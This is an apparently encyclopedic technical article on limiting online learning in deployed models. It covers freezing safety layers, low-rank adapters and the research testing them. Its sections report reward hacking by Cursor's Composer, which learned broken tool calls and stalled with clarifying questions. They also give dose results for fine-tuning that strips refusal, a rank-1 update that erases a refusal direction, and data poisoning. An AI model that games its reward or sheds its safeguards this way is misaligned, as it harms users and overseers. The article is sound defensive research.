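# Bounded adaptation: limiting what online learning may change in a deployed model

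## What it means to limit online learning

Bounded adaptation is the practice of letting an AI system keep learning after release while limiting what that learning may change. In most systems, the developer trains, tests and releases a model whose parameters then stay fixed until the next release. In others, user ratings, tool results and notes on earlier work alter the model or its records, which changes later answers. A developer who wants the benefit of this learning, and wants the pre-release tests to remain informative, has to decide which parts may change and how far.

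Online learning means any change to a deployed system that comes from data it encounters in use and lasts beyond one session. A chatbot that saves a note and reads it back the next week has learned online, even though its weights haven't changed. Using a remark from earlier in the same conversation doesn't count if the chatbot loses it when the conversation closes.

### How use changes a system

The state of a deployed system has up to three parts. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that turn a request into a reply. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer can train while the original weights stay fixed. Stored memory is whatever the system writes down and reads later: notes, logged cases, the index that retrieves them. With $\theta$ for the weights, $a$ for the adapter and $m$ for the memory, the state after $t$ updates is $s_t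 = (\theta_t, a_t, m_t)$, and an update rule $U$ turns that state and a batch of data $D_t$ from use into the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = U(s_t, D_t).$$

The system answers a request $x$ by drawing a reply $y$ from a probability distribution $\pi_{s_t}(y \mid x)$. Past sessions affect later replies only through the state $s_t$, so limiting the state could limit their effect.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, define a learning rule more broadly, as a map from the whole history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over policies (a policy is a way of choosing actions). A learner has stopped when its rule settles on one policy for good. Their example is a network with 64 parameters trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps. The network settles if the step size shrinks to zero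 and otherwise keeps searching indefinitely.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, meaning language models that plan and use tools, as repeating a loop of five stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. The last stage updates the policy, value estimates, memory and retrieval indexes, so a system with frozen weights can still learn if its indexes keep changing.

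### Which products learn from use

Large language models have mostly stayed static. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model is trained in new ones.

The clearest exception comes from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion with a keypress or ignores it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, written with two colleagues at the company, explains how those choices train the model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

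$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it pays only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The update then makes rewarded choices likelier. Its estimate of the right direction holds only for suggestions that the current model produced, so Cursor has to keep putting new versions in front of users. One round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

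*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Each cycle takes about five hours. The engineers collect billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of interaction, turn users' reactions into rewards, update the model, run the new version through evaluation suites, and deploy it if they find no significant regression. In a comparison on live traffic for Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Online learning may change all the model's weights here, and the limit is a test for regressions against the previous version. Such a test can let through a small loss in each cycle, several times a day.

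SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Both engineering accounts predate the sale.

Outside language models, the practice is older. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers and riders with an algorithm that updates its estimates from the outcome of each match. Behdin and colleagues call it the first documented case in that industry and cite over $30 million in added yearly revenue. Lyft's engineers wrote that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself. Before the global rollout, they ran long experiments that alternated policies in live markets.

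Evidence for other products is thinner. Trajectory, a startup, sells this kind of loop to other companies. According to MediaPost, it retrains customers' models weekly and aims to update them hourly or at every interaction. In November 2026 Inc. Russia reported that the platform had opened to the public, that Harvey and Rogo use it to train models in contract analysis and business valuation, and that the founders insist on human control of the training. Both outlets relay the seller's claims. xAI's statement of July 2025 is even weaker evidence. After its Grok chatbot made antisemitic remarks on X, xAI wrote that the site's millions of users helped it find where to update the model, CBS News reported. That is equally consistent with online learning and with engineers reading complaints and retraining the model by hand.

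### Whether to adapt at all

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning, and they give four reasons a fixed policy can become inadequate. The system's own actions change its environment, as when a recommender shifts what its users like. Seasons, wear and markets also change the environment. Regulators and owners revise the system's goals. And the system meets cases that its finite training did not include. They argue that if the world is too complex for the system to reach an optimal policy, and the system still receives a reward signal after release, then no policy it can reach remains the best, so it loses performance if it stops learning. The argument does not apply to cases such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game. In a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusted, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while a continual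 learner kept its performance.

They also answer the objection that a fixed policy is safer because testers can catalogue its failures. In a changing world, they reply, a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, and both carry risk. This argument is strongest for machines like the pendulum, where wear makes the old behavior dangerous. It is weaker for a rule such as "give no one instructions for making a nerve agent", which does not become outdated, although the tricks people use to get around it do change. The argument also needs a reward signal that developers can trust. Their examples are clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions, which measure usefulness but contain almost no information about a harm that occurs once in a million replies.

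*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning in deployment is limited by "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Between release and retirement, a model file accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers act as attackers), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off, all of which apply to that exact file. Once the weights change, these assessments no longer describe the model in use.

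Repeating every check after each update is rarely practical. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls exhaustive regression testing impractical for models that steer robots from images and instructions, and warns of "safety drift" that may go unnoticed until something fails. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that guarantees hold only under their original assumptions, so developers must determine which checks to repeat after each update. Both claims are judgments from surveys of the field, and neither is based on measured failure rates.

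The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Behdin and colleagues want developers to treat saved versions of a model as evolving rather than as versioned artifacts, yet they also advise keeping a fallback policy to switch to when the learner behaves unexpectedly. A fallback is useful only if someone has assessed it and it has not changed since. They also note in a footnote that a learner that stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of some policy could be counted as having stopped. Bounded adaptation is therefore worthwhile only if some $\varepsilon$ is large enough to allow the useful continual learning they want and small enough for the old tests still to apply.

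### Three kinds of limit, and what a proof has to connect

The reference model is the fixed, assessed version against which a developer compares every later version. A safety specification is a measurable property that every updated version must satisfy. A typical one limits the harmful-output rate, the probability that a reply to a request drawn from a stated distribution is harmful in a specified way. "The assistant stays safe" is not a safety specification because no measurement could contradict it.

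A limit can restrict which part of the model changes, how far that part moves, or how much the outputs may differ, and developers can combine these limits. The writable part is the set of parameters or stored records that online learning may change; everything else is frozen. A limit on distance has the form $\|w_t - w_0\| \le r$, where $w_t$ is the writable part after $t$ updates, $w_0$ is its value in the reference model, and $r$ is the maximum distance. A limit on outputs has the form $D(\pi_t(\cdot \mid x), \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)) \le \varepsilon$, where $\pi_t$ and $\pi_0$ are the updated and reference models' distributions over replies to a prompt $x$, $D$ measures the difference between them (often the KL divergence), and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum difference.

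Liu and colleagues limit how far learning may move each weight. Their models store weights in 4 bits, so each stored value stands for a small interval of real values, and a weight may move only within its own interval. Rounding the updated weights therefore gives back the released file bit for bit, on up to 24 billion weights at once, except for one weight in each of two long runs. Liu and colleagues state that the updated model is a different function and that the released model's validation does not carry over to it.

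A model can fail even when every weight is within its limit. In one failed run, training had already diverged when the weights were forced back into their intervals. Every weight was then within its limit, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million. An intact 4-bit model in the same paper scored about 11 and 29 on two bodies of text.

So a bound on parameters becomes a bound on harm only through a chain of further proofs:

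$$\|w_t - w_0\| \le r \;\Rightarrow\; \text{outputs within } \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{actions within } \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{harm rate} \le h.$$

The first arrow depends on how much replies can change when weights move by $r$. It failed in the diverged run, where the permitted interval was wide enough to include a ruined model. The middle arrow, from replies to actions, is nearly automatic for a chatbot, whose replies are its actions. It is much harder to establish for an agent because, as Qi and colleagues point out, a minor error early in a sequence of steps can cascade into high-impact actions. The last arrow depends on which actions cause the harm and how rare they are. The main advantage of limiting outputs directly is that it skips the first arrow. Freezing most of the model without limiting the rest doesn't provide the bound on weight change that the chain starts from,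 because the unfrozen weights can still move any distance.

### Where the trouble comes from

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that even benign updates can cause forgetting and a loss of alignment, the model's trained disposition to behave as its developers intend. Cursor's engineers saw something similar in ordinary use of their model, Composer. Their pipeline originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, so a broken call on a task it was likely to fail never drew a negative reward, and training came to favor broken calls. In another case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since unwritten code could not lower its reward. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. They write that editing rates would otherwise have dropped steeply.

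Accidental contamination means bad examples that nobody planted. Behdin and colleagues give the case of a worn sensor that sends misleading readings. A logging error might also swap approval and disapproval for a day, or users might rate a dangerous answer highly because it was fluent and they did not know it was dangerous.

In data poisoning, a hostile contributor supplies data in order to change the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* lists it, along with the accidental unlearning of safety training, as a way for a safe model to drift. When the data is honest and the drift is accidental, a developer can learn from past updates how large the effect tends to be. But an attacker who knows the limit will look for the most harmful change it still permits. Past averages don't show how harmful that change could be, so the developer needs a worst-case guarantee.

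### An assistant that learns every night

Suppose an assistant gives one million replies a day. Its reference model gives a specified kind of harmful reply once per million replies, which would be about one a day at that volume. Each night the developer updates the assistant using that day's user ratings.

Harm this rare is easy to miss. If one update raised the rate a hundredfold, the assistant would give about a hundred such replies the next day, but more than 999,900 of its million replies could still match the reference model's word for word, and the average rating would hardly change. Slow growth is no easier to detect. If each nightly update raised the rate by 1%, no one could detect the change in a day's traffic, but after a year the rate would be $1.01^{365} \approx 38$ times the reference rate. Each of the 365 versions would have looked fine compared with the one before it. For this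 reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on systems that learn to predict their surroundings, warns against taking one successful update as evidence of lasting assurance and recommends preserving a configuration that operators can return to.

The developer of the nightly assistant can work through the problem in this order, since most steps need a choice or a number from the one before:

1. State the specification: which replies count as harmful, over which requests, and what rate is too high.
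2. Choose the writable part, ideally the smallest one that can still hold what the ratings have to teach.
3. Size the limit, by working back from the tolerable rate to how far that part may move.
4. Anchor each night's version to the reference model, and not to the previous night's.
5. Cap the sources, so that no single user or small group can supply most of the push.
6. Prove stability, meaning that the limit still holds after hundreds of updates with noisy ratings.
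7. Test the updated assistant with requests chosen to draw out the harmful reply, since a day's ordinary traffic would show about one.

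## Freezing layers that matter for safety

The most direct way to choose the writable part of a network is to find the part that carries a safety behavior, usually the refusal of harmful requests, freeze it, and let online learning change the rest. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. The nightly assistant's updates are repeated fine-tuning.

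A language model is a stack of layers, which researchers number from 0 at the bottom, where the request enters. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32. Each layer takes in the hidden state, a vector of numbers for every token, and passes a revised one up to the next layer. The top layer's vector determines the next token. Freezing then takes three steps:

1. Locate the layers, or the single neurons, on which refusal depends.
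2. Set their gradients to zero. A weight's gradient gives the direction and size of its next training step, so a weight with a zero gradient stays where it is.
3. Train all the other weights as usual.

With $g_t$ for the gradients and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(M \odot g_t),$$

where the mask $M$ holds 0 for each frozen weight and 1 for each writable one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

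If the developer freezes every layer from 0 to $b$, along with the table that turns tokens into vectors, the hidden state leaving layer $b$ for a given text will exactly match the reference model's, however many updates follow. The layers above $b$ can still turn that state into a different reply. Freezing only a band of middle layers guarantees less, because updates to the layers below can change its input. Neither approach guarantees that the model will still refuse harmful requests, so experiments are needed to test this.

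### How researchers locate refusal

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, began by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. They put 100 ordinary and 100 malicious questions into one template and recorded the hidden state at its last position. The template always ends in the same way, so this vector enters the network identical for every question, and any later difference comes from how the layers processed the question. For each layer $k$ they averaged, over 500 random draws,

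$$\angle(v^k_n, v^k_m) - \angle(v^k_n, v^k_{n'}),$$

where $v^k_n$ and $v^k_{n'}$ are the vectors for two ordinary questions, $v^k_m$ is the vector for a malicious one, and $\angle$ is the angle between two vectors. The gap was close to zero in the first layers, opened in the middle of the stack and then leveled off. It did not appear in the base versions of three of the models, which had no training in refusal. The comparison shows where a model starts to process the two kinds of question differently. It can't show that refusal depends on those layers.

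To test how refusal depends on particular layers, the same team multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a factor near 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless questions the model refused. Each question contained an alarming verb, like "How to kill the process". The effect was easier to see in these mistaken refusals than in refusals of malicious questions, which were already near their maximum. In Llama-2-7b-chat, scaling up the weights in layers 6 to 14 raised the count from 169 to 297, more than scaling any other range they tried. The same search found layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. They called these ranges "safety layers".

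Which layers appear to matter for safety depends on the method used to find them. Li, Yao and colleagues mention a concurrent study that pruned layers instead of scaling them and found a completely different range in Llama-2-chat. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, scaled one layer at a time, starting from layer 11, and found Llama 3 most sensitive at layer 13, just outside the band of 6 to 12. They use that layer to filter training data and do not freeze any layers. *SLDR* (2026) adds that strengthening some layers makes a model refuse less, so layers differ in the direction of their effect on refusal as well as its size.

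A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, for instance to predict whether a request is harmful. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) trained probes on six checkpoints (saved versions of models) and applied them, unchanged, to the same checkpoints after fine-tuning on harmful examples had nearly eliminated refusal. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones with a probability of 0.750 to 0.995. New probes on three base models that had never learned to refuse scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the same measure. So a probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its reply. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), a probe for harmfulness kept an accuracy of 0.98 after fine-tuning, while the accuracy of a probe for the choice between refusing and complying collapsed.

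Activation patching comes closer to a causal test. Lee and colleagues ran the untouched and damaged models on the same text and replaced the damaged model's hidden state at one layer with the untouched model's, both while it read the request and at every token of its reply. They then checked whether the damaged model refused. On Llama-3.1-8B, patching layer 12 left the refusal rate at 0.05 or lower, while patching layer 15 raised it to between 0.77 and 0.91. Patching in the untouched model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt restored almost no refusals. They define the recovery depth $\ell^*$ as the shallowest measured layer where patching restores at least half as much refusal as patching the top layer does. Across the six checkpoints, $\ell^*$ was between 47% and 81% of the way up the model's layers.

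Lee and colleagues found that freezing every layer up to $\ell^*$ did not prevent the damage from fine-tuning, although patching suggests that the damage sits at or below $\ell^*$. When patching gives the layers above $\ell^*$ a sound input, they can still produce a refusal, even though fine-tuning has changed them too.

### Results in favor of freezing

Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), a method from Li, Yao and colleagues, freezes a model's safety layers and trains the rest. They first tested it on three datasets with no harmful content: 1,000 ordinary conversations, 4,000 whose answers open with an eager phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", and 3,000 in which half pair that opening with a trigger in the question. They then measured each model's harmful rate, the share of 520 malicious questions it was willing to answer. Averaged over four small models, unrestricted fine-tuning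 raised this rate by 25.53 points on the ordinary conversations, 58.03 on the eager answers and 57.93 on the triggered ones. SPPFT raised it by 3.51, 2.84 and 4.42 points. Both methods scored nearly the same on the new task and on a general-knowledge test.

Another of their tests is closer to learning from ratings. They trained on pairs of replies in which the harmful reply counted as the better one, much as hostile users might rate them. With the safety layers frozen, the harmful rate ended between 10.8% and 16.4%, compared with 26.5% to 41.6% without the freeze. Even with the freeze, Llama-2-7b-chat's rate rose from 1.35% to 12.1%.

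Freezing a model's bottom layers can greatly reduce the harm that fine-tuning does to its safety. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on ten identity-shifting examples, which recast the model as an absolutely obedient agent. Its jailbreak rate, the share of harmful test requests it answered, was then 99.80%. Freezing the bottom three layers during training lowered the rate to 79.61%, and freezing the bottom six lowered it to 1.15%.

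They argue that the unfrozen model had not really lost its ability to refuse, since training on ten refusals brought its safety score back from 0% to about 99%. In their account, changes begin in the bottom layers and accumulate on the way up. For a simplified network of $L$ linear layers they bound the shift in the final output by

$$L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X^0\|,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the change in each layer's weights, $\delta$ limits the size of the weights themselves and $X^0$ is the input. Freezing six of 32 layers leaves 26 that contribute to the shift, which lowers the factor $L$ by about a fifth. That is far too little to explain a fall from 99.80% to 1.15%, so the mechanism remains a conjecture. Zheng and colleagues also state that they did not mean this experiment to present freezing as a defense against jailbreaks.

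The result reversed when the same model was trained on different data. As a control for SPPFT, Li, Yao and colleagues froze layers 0 to 5 of Llama-2-7b-chat, again the bottom six. After training on the 4,000 eager answers, the harmful rate was 70.96%, compared with 58.85% with nothing frozen. After training on the 1,000 ordinary conversations, it was 33.65%, compared with 10.58%.

### Freezing single neurons

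Freezing whole layers also freezes many weights that have nothing to do with refusal. A narrower approach is to freeze only the neurons that matter for refusal. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified such neurons and showed that removing them raised the success rate of attacks from 0 to over 90% while the model stayed about as useful. Freezing them protected refusal only against minor changes, perhaps because fine-tuning opened new pathways around them. Li, Yao and colleagues repeated the test with as large a share of the weights frozen as in SPPFT. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a harmful rate of 43.65% with the neurons frozen and 44.42% with nothing frozen.

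Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that the weakness of freezing is that it works on individual entries of a weight matrix. They argue that refusal is stored as a pattern spread over many entries, so fine-tuning can still change the pattern through the others when the most important entries are frozen. On Llama-2-7B, a score for unsafe behavior after fine-tuning, averaged over four kinds of attack prompt, was 53.84 with nothing frozen. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the safety-relevant weights lowered it to 33.95, 21.44 and 18.43.

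Their alternative first rewrites each weight matrix in a new basis. They record the hidden states $H$ that reach the matrix while the model processes harmful prompts paired with refusals, decompose $HH^\top = U\Sigma U^\top$, and express the weights as $\tilde W = WU$. Each column of $\tilde W$ then describes how the layer responds to one direction that is common in those prompts. They freeze the coefficients to which the loss on the refusals is most sensitive and train the others. Freezing 10% of these coefficients gave a score of 14.67, better than freezing half of the original weights. This test measured the side effects of training on a new task, and deliberate training on harmful examples would be a harder test.

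*NeST* (2026) instead strengthens refusal by training only the safety neurons and freezing everything else. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) freezes the known safety neurons and then gradually prunes them, which makes refusal form in other neurons as well. If training can build refusal in new places, a list of the current safety neurons is a poor guide to everything that could switch refusal off.

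### What a hundred harmful examples do

In a harder test of freezing, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints from four model families on 5 to 100 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, then measured refusal on separate harmful requests. For each checkpoint, they froze every layer from the bottom up to its recovery depth, which meant layers 0 to 17 on Llama-3.1-8B and 40 of 48 layers on Yi-1.5-9B. Before fine-tuning, the models refused at least 91% of the test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with those layers frozen, all six refused between 0% and 4%.

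Freezing 18 of 32 layers also takes away more than half of the weights that training could use, which might protect refusal whichever layers the developer picks. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues ran a matched control that froze the same number of layers at the other end of the stack. If the chosen layers do better than the matched ones, their position matters. If both do equally well, the benefit may come simply from having fewer weights to train. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, as refusal rates over three training runs, show where position matters and where nothing helps:

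| Training data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Matched control, layers 14–31 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| 100 examples, 5% harmful | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 |
| 100 examples, 15% harmful | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
| 100 examples, 35% harmful | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |

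When the training data was purely harmful, freezing layers in Llama-3.1-8B still worked with ten examples but failed by twenty-five. This explains much of the difference between the result of Zheng and colleagues, who used ten examples, and the failure at a hundred. Their examples were also of a different kind, because they changed the model's role instead of teaching it harmful answers.

The threshold also depends on the checkpoint. At 25 harmful examples, the freeze kept the refusal rate at 0.95 to 0.98 on OLMo-2-7B, but only at 0.33 to 0.60 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.21 to 0.52 on Tulu-3-8B. On Yi-1.5-9B, at ten examples, the refusal rate was 0.85 to 0.93 with the freeze and 0.80 to 0.87 with the matched control, so the result is only weak evidence that the choice of layers mattered.

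Lee and colleagues then froze the exact layer bands that Li, Yao and colleagues had published and fine-tuned the same four models on a hundred harmful examples. The refusal rate ended between 0.00 and 0.19, and they could not distinguish freezing any of the published bands from freezing an equally wide band elsewhere. They attribute the difference from the original results to the data, and say the original evaluation of SPPFT used only backdoor and ordinary instruction data.

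That description leaves out a test in which Li, Yao and colleagues mixed 50, 100 or 200 malicious examples into 1,000 ordinary ones. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the harmful rate with SPPFT was 7.9%, 25.6% and 68.3% respectively, against 26.0%, 53.7% and 93.5% with nothing frozen. Phi-3-mini reached 78.8% with 200 malicious examples. The protection therefore already weakened in the original experiments as the number of malicious examples rose.

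These mixtures also show that neither the number nor the share of harmful examples is enough on its own to predict failure. Fifty harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones did modest damage with SPPFT, while twenty-five on their own overcame the freeze on Llama-3.1-8B, and ten on their own did little. The two papers used different models, training settings and measures, so neither provides a safe count or percentage that a developer could apply to another system.

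### Where the damage went

After the freeze failed, Lee and colleagues patched the new damaged models in the same way. On Llama-3.1-8B, the recovery depth was layer 15 with nothing frozen. It moved to layer 27 or 28 with layers 0 to 17 frozen, and to 29 or 30 with layers 0 to 23 frozen. It stayed at 15 with only layers 0 to 5 frozen, which left layer 15 free to change. Some upward shift is unavoidable when the freeze covers layer 15, because frozen layers are identical in both models and a patch there changes nothing, but the size of the shift is an empirical finding. On the other five checkpoints, the new depth was two to nine layers above the frozen boundary.

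The reverse patch copied the damaged model's hidden state into the untouched one. On Llama-3.1-8B, doing this at layer 28 cut the refusal rate from at least 0.93 to zero. Patching in a state from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the rate at 0.78 to 0.85. The upper layers carry the damage in the frozen run.

This explains why freezing the layers where the damage had been correctly located was a poor defense. When every layer was writable, fine-tuning also changed layers 18 to 31, but those changes did not abolish refusal by themselves, since a clean state at layer 15 was enough to restore it. With the lower layers frozen, the same kind of data produced larger changes in the upper ones. As Lee and colleagues raised the boundary below which layers were frozen, the total size of the update fell to 0.55 times that of the unrestricted one, while the average change in each trainable matrix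 grew to 1.57 times. The recovery depth describes the damage from one training run, and training under a different restriction can damage refusal in other layers.

Freezing a middle band of layers has another weakness, because it leaves the bottom layers writable. When Lee and colleagues left only the bottom four layers writable, the refusal rate fell to 0.32 or lower on all six checkpoints. SPPFT leaves those four layers writable in every model for which Li, Yao and colleagues reported a band. The clearest case where the refusal rate stayed high was OLMo-2-13B with only the top layer writable, where it remained between 0.90 and 0.96.

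### Why a second scorer still found a benefit

Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it was coherent and its opening matched a list of phrases such as "I cannot". They also used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, to classify every reply. By Llama-Guard's classifications, the freeze helped on all six checkpoints, even at a hundred harmful examples. The share of replies classified as unsafe fell from 0.89–0.95 to 0.23–0.63 on OLMo-2-13B, but only from 0.94–0.98 to 0.89–0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B. The matched control showed almost none of this benefit.

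The two scorers differ on replies that avoid harm without using a stock refusal. Among 1,800 replies from the frozen runs, 30% matched no refusal phrase but received a "safe" label, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. The replies were fluent, with a median length of 55 words, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, one model repeated the request and called it illegal and unethical.

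A refusal rate near zero therefore overstates the harm, so a safety specification about harmful output should not measure refusal alone. But the benefit is too small to make freezing layers an adequate safeguard, because about nine in ten replies from Llama-3.1-8B were still unsafe.

### When to freeze, and how failure shows

Freezing suits accidental contamination, when the developer controls the training run and filters the data well enough that only a few harmful examples get through. It doesn't protect against a contributor who can choose how much harmful data to send. If the developer of the nightly assistant trains on 10,000 rated replies and 1% of them reward harm, that is 100 harmful examples in one night. The experiments don't show whether the effect would depend on the number of harmful examples or on their share of the data. These safety tests also didn't include repeated nightly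 fine-tuning, so harmful examples that do no damage in one night could still do damage over many.

Freezing layers can help or hurt later learning, depending on what the updates have to teach. Zheng and colleagues found that freezing six layers raised the average score on a series of eight instruction-following tasks from 47.38 to 51.91. When the training data contained new facts, freezing the same layers lowered the success rate from 62.47% to 51.49%. Freezing would therefore do little harm to an assistant that mostly learns tone and format from its ratings, but more to one that has to learn a new product catalogue.

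When freezing layers fails to preserve refusal, the failure is easy to miss. The frozen weights still match the reference model bit for bit, and a harmfulness probe may still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Performance on the new task doesn't reveal the failure either. In Lee and colleagues' training mixtures, the model with frozen layers had nearly the same error on held-out task answers with 5% harmful data, when it still mostly refused harmful requests, as with 15%, when refusal had collapsed.

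The developer has to send harmful requests to each updated version and count refusals and harmful replies separately. Before relying on a freeze, the developer can test it at increasing doses on the actual model, alongside a matched control, to find the dose at which it fails. Reporting the dose range is one of five checks that Lee and colleagues propose for such defenses.

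## Confining updates to adapters and removable weight changes

An adapter leaves every original weight fixed, unlike freezing some layers, which still lets training overwrite the others. The most common design is low-rank adaptation (LoRA; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021).

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, each of which multiplies an input vector $x$. LoRA replaces such a matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, by

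$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, usually far smaller than $d$ and $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model at first gives exactly the reference model's outputs. The adapter reduces each input to $r$ numbers, $Ax$, and uses them to weight the $r$ columns of $B$, so it can move the matrix's output only along those $r$ directions.

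A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 as an example, and at that rank the matrix's adapter has $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ weights, or 0.39% as many.

### What an adapter makes easier

Because $W_0$ never changes, the assessed weights remain available for comparison. The adapter is also small enough to keep and inspect. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB by adapting two matrices per layer at rank 4. At those sizes, a year of nightly versions would take about 13 GB as adapters and 128 TB as full models.

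While the adapter stays separate, the developer can restore the reference weights by detaching it. Developers can also merge the adapter by storing the sum $W_0 + BA$, so that replies take no extra time. Subtracting $BA$ then recovers $W_0$ up to rounding error, so a developer who needs the exact original weights should keep a copy.

Subtraction gets harder over a series of updates. If each night adds its own change, the weights after $t$ nights are

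$$W_t = W_0 + \Delta W_1 + \dots + \Delta W_t,$$

and subtracting every change returns $W_0$. Subtracting only the change from night 40 leaves those from night 41 onward, which training had fitted to a model that still contained it. Nobody has assessed that combination. It is safer to return to the version from night 39 and retrain from there.

Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, use a removable adapter to preserve a model's safety during fine-tuning. Before any user data arrives, the provider trains an adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The provider attaches this adapter, keeps it frozen while a second adapter learns from the user's data, and then removes the first adapter. Since the temporarily corrupted model already gives harmful answers, the second adapter learns little from harmful examples in the user's data. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct's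 lower layers, gradients from both harmful and harmless data pushed the aligned model away from safety, while the corrupted model's gradients had almost no component in that direction. The defense should be weaker against kinds of harm that the first adapter did not learn, because those would still produce large gradients.

### Whether a low rank limits harm

The rank limits how many directions an update can use in each matrix. It doesn't limit how far the update moves along them, or what those directions do. Suppose refusal depends on one direction in the hidden state, given by a vector $z$ of length 1. The rank-1 update $\Delta W = -z z^\top W_0$ gives

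$$(W_0 + \Delta W)x = W_0 x - z\,(z^\top W_0 x),$$

which is the old output with everything along $z$ removed, for every input $x$. For the matrix above, an adapter with 8,192 weights could do this. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that a single direction controls refusal, and Kim and colleagues cite later evidence for several directions, one of them dominant. Either way, a low rank leaves room for serious damage.

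Ordinary training can also produce damaging low-rank updates. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, harmful fine-tuning used rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices of each layer, through which tokens exchange information. On Llama-3.1-8B, these adapters have about 13.6 million trained weights, or 0.17% of the model's 8 billion. After training on 100 harmful examples with no layers frozen, all six checkpoints refused at most 6% of harmful requests.

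Adapters can also spread harm beyond the subject of the training data. Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehavior that a model can acquire from narrow harmful data, such as code with unmarked security holes. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 such pieces of code and then asked it eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. A judge model scored 800 replies at each rank. The share that was coherent and misaligned fell as the rank rose:

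| Adapter rank | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, gave 0.3% with the same data. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a specialized skill for insecure code, so training instead amplifies the model's existing general tendency to misbehave. Consistent with this, low-rank updates moved the hidden states toward a direction associated with misaligned replies, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it.

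The pattern did not hold for the 7B and 14B versions of the same model, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning also caused misalignment when the training data was bad medical advice instead of insecure code, with about 22% of the 32B model's replies misaligned. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around rank 50. In *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, even an adapter on a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was enough to cause misalignment.

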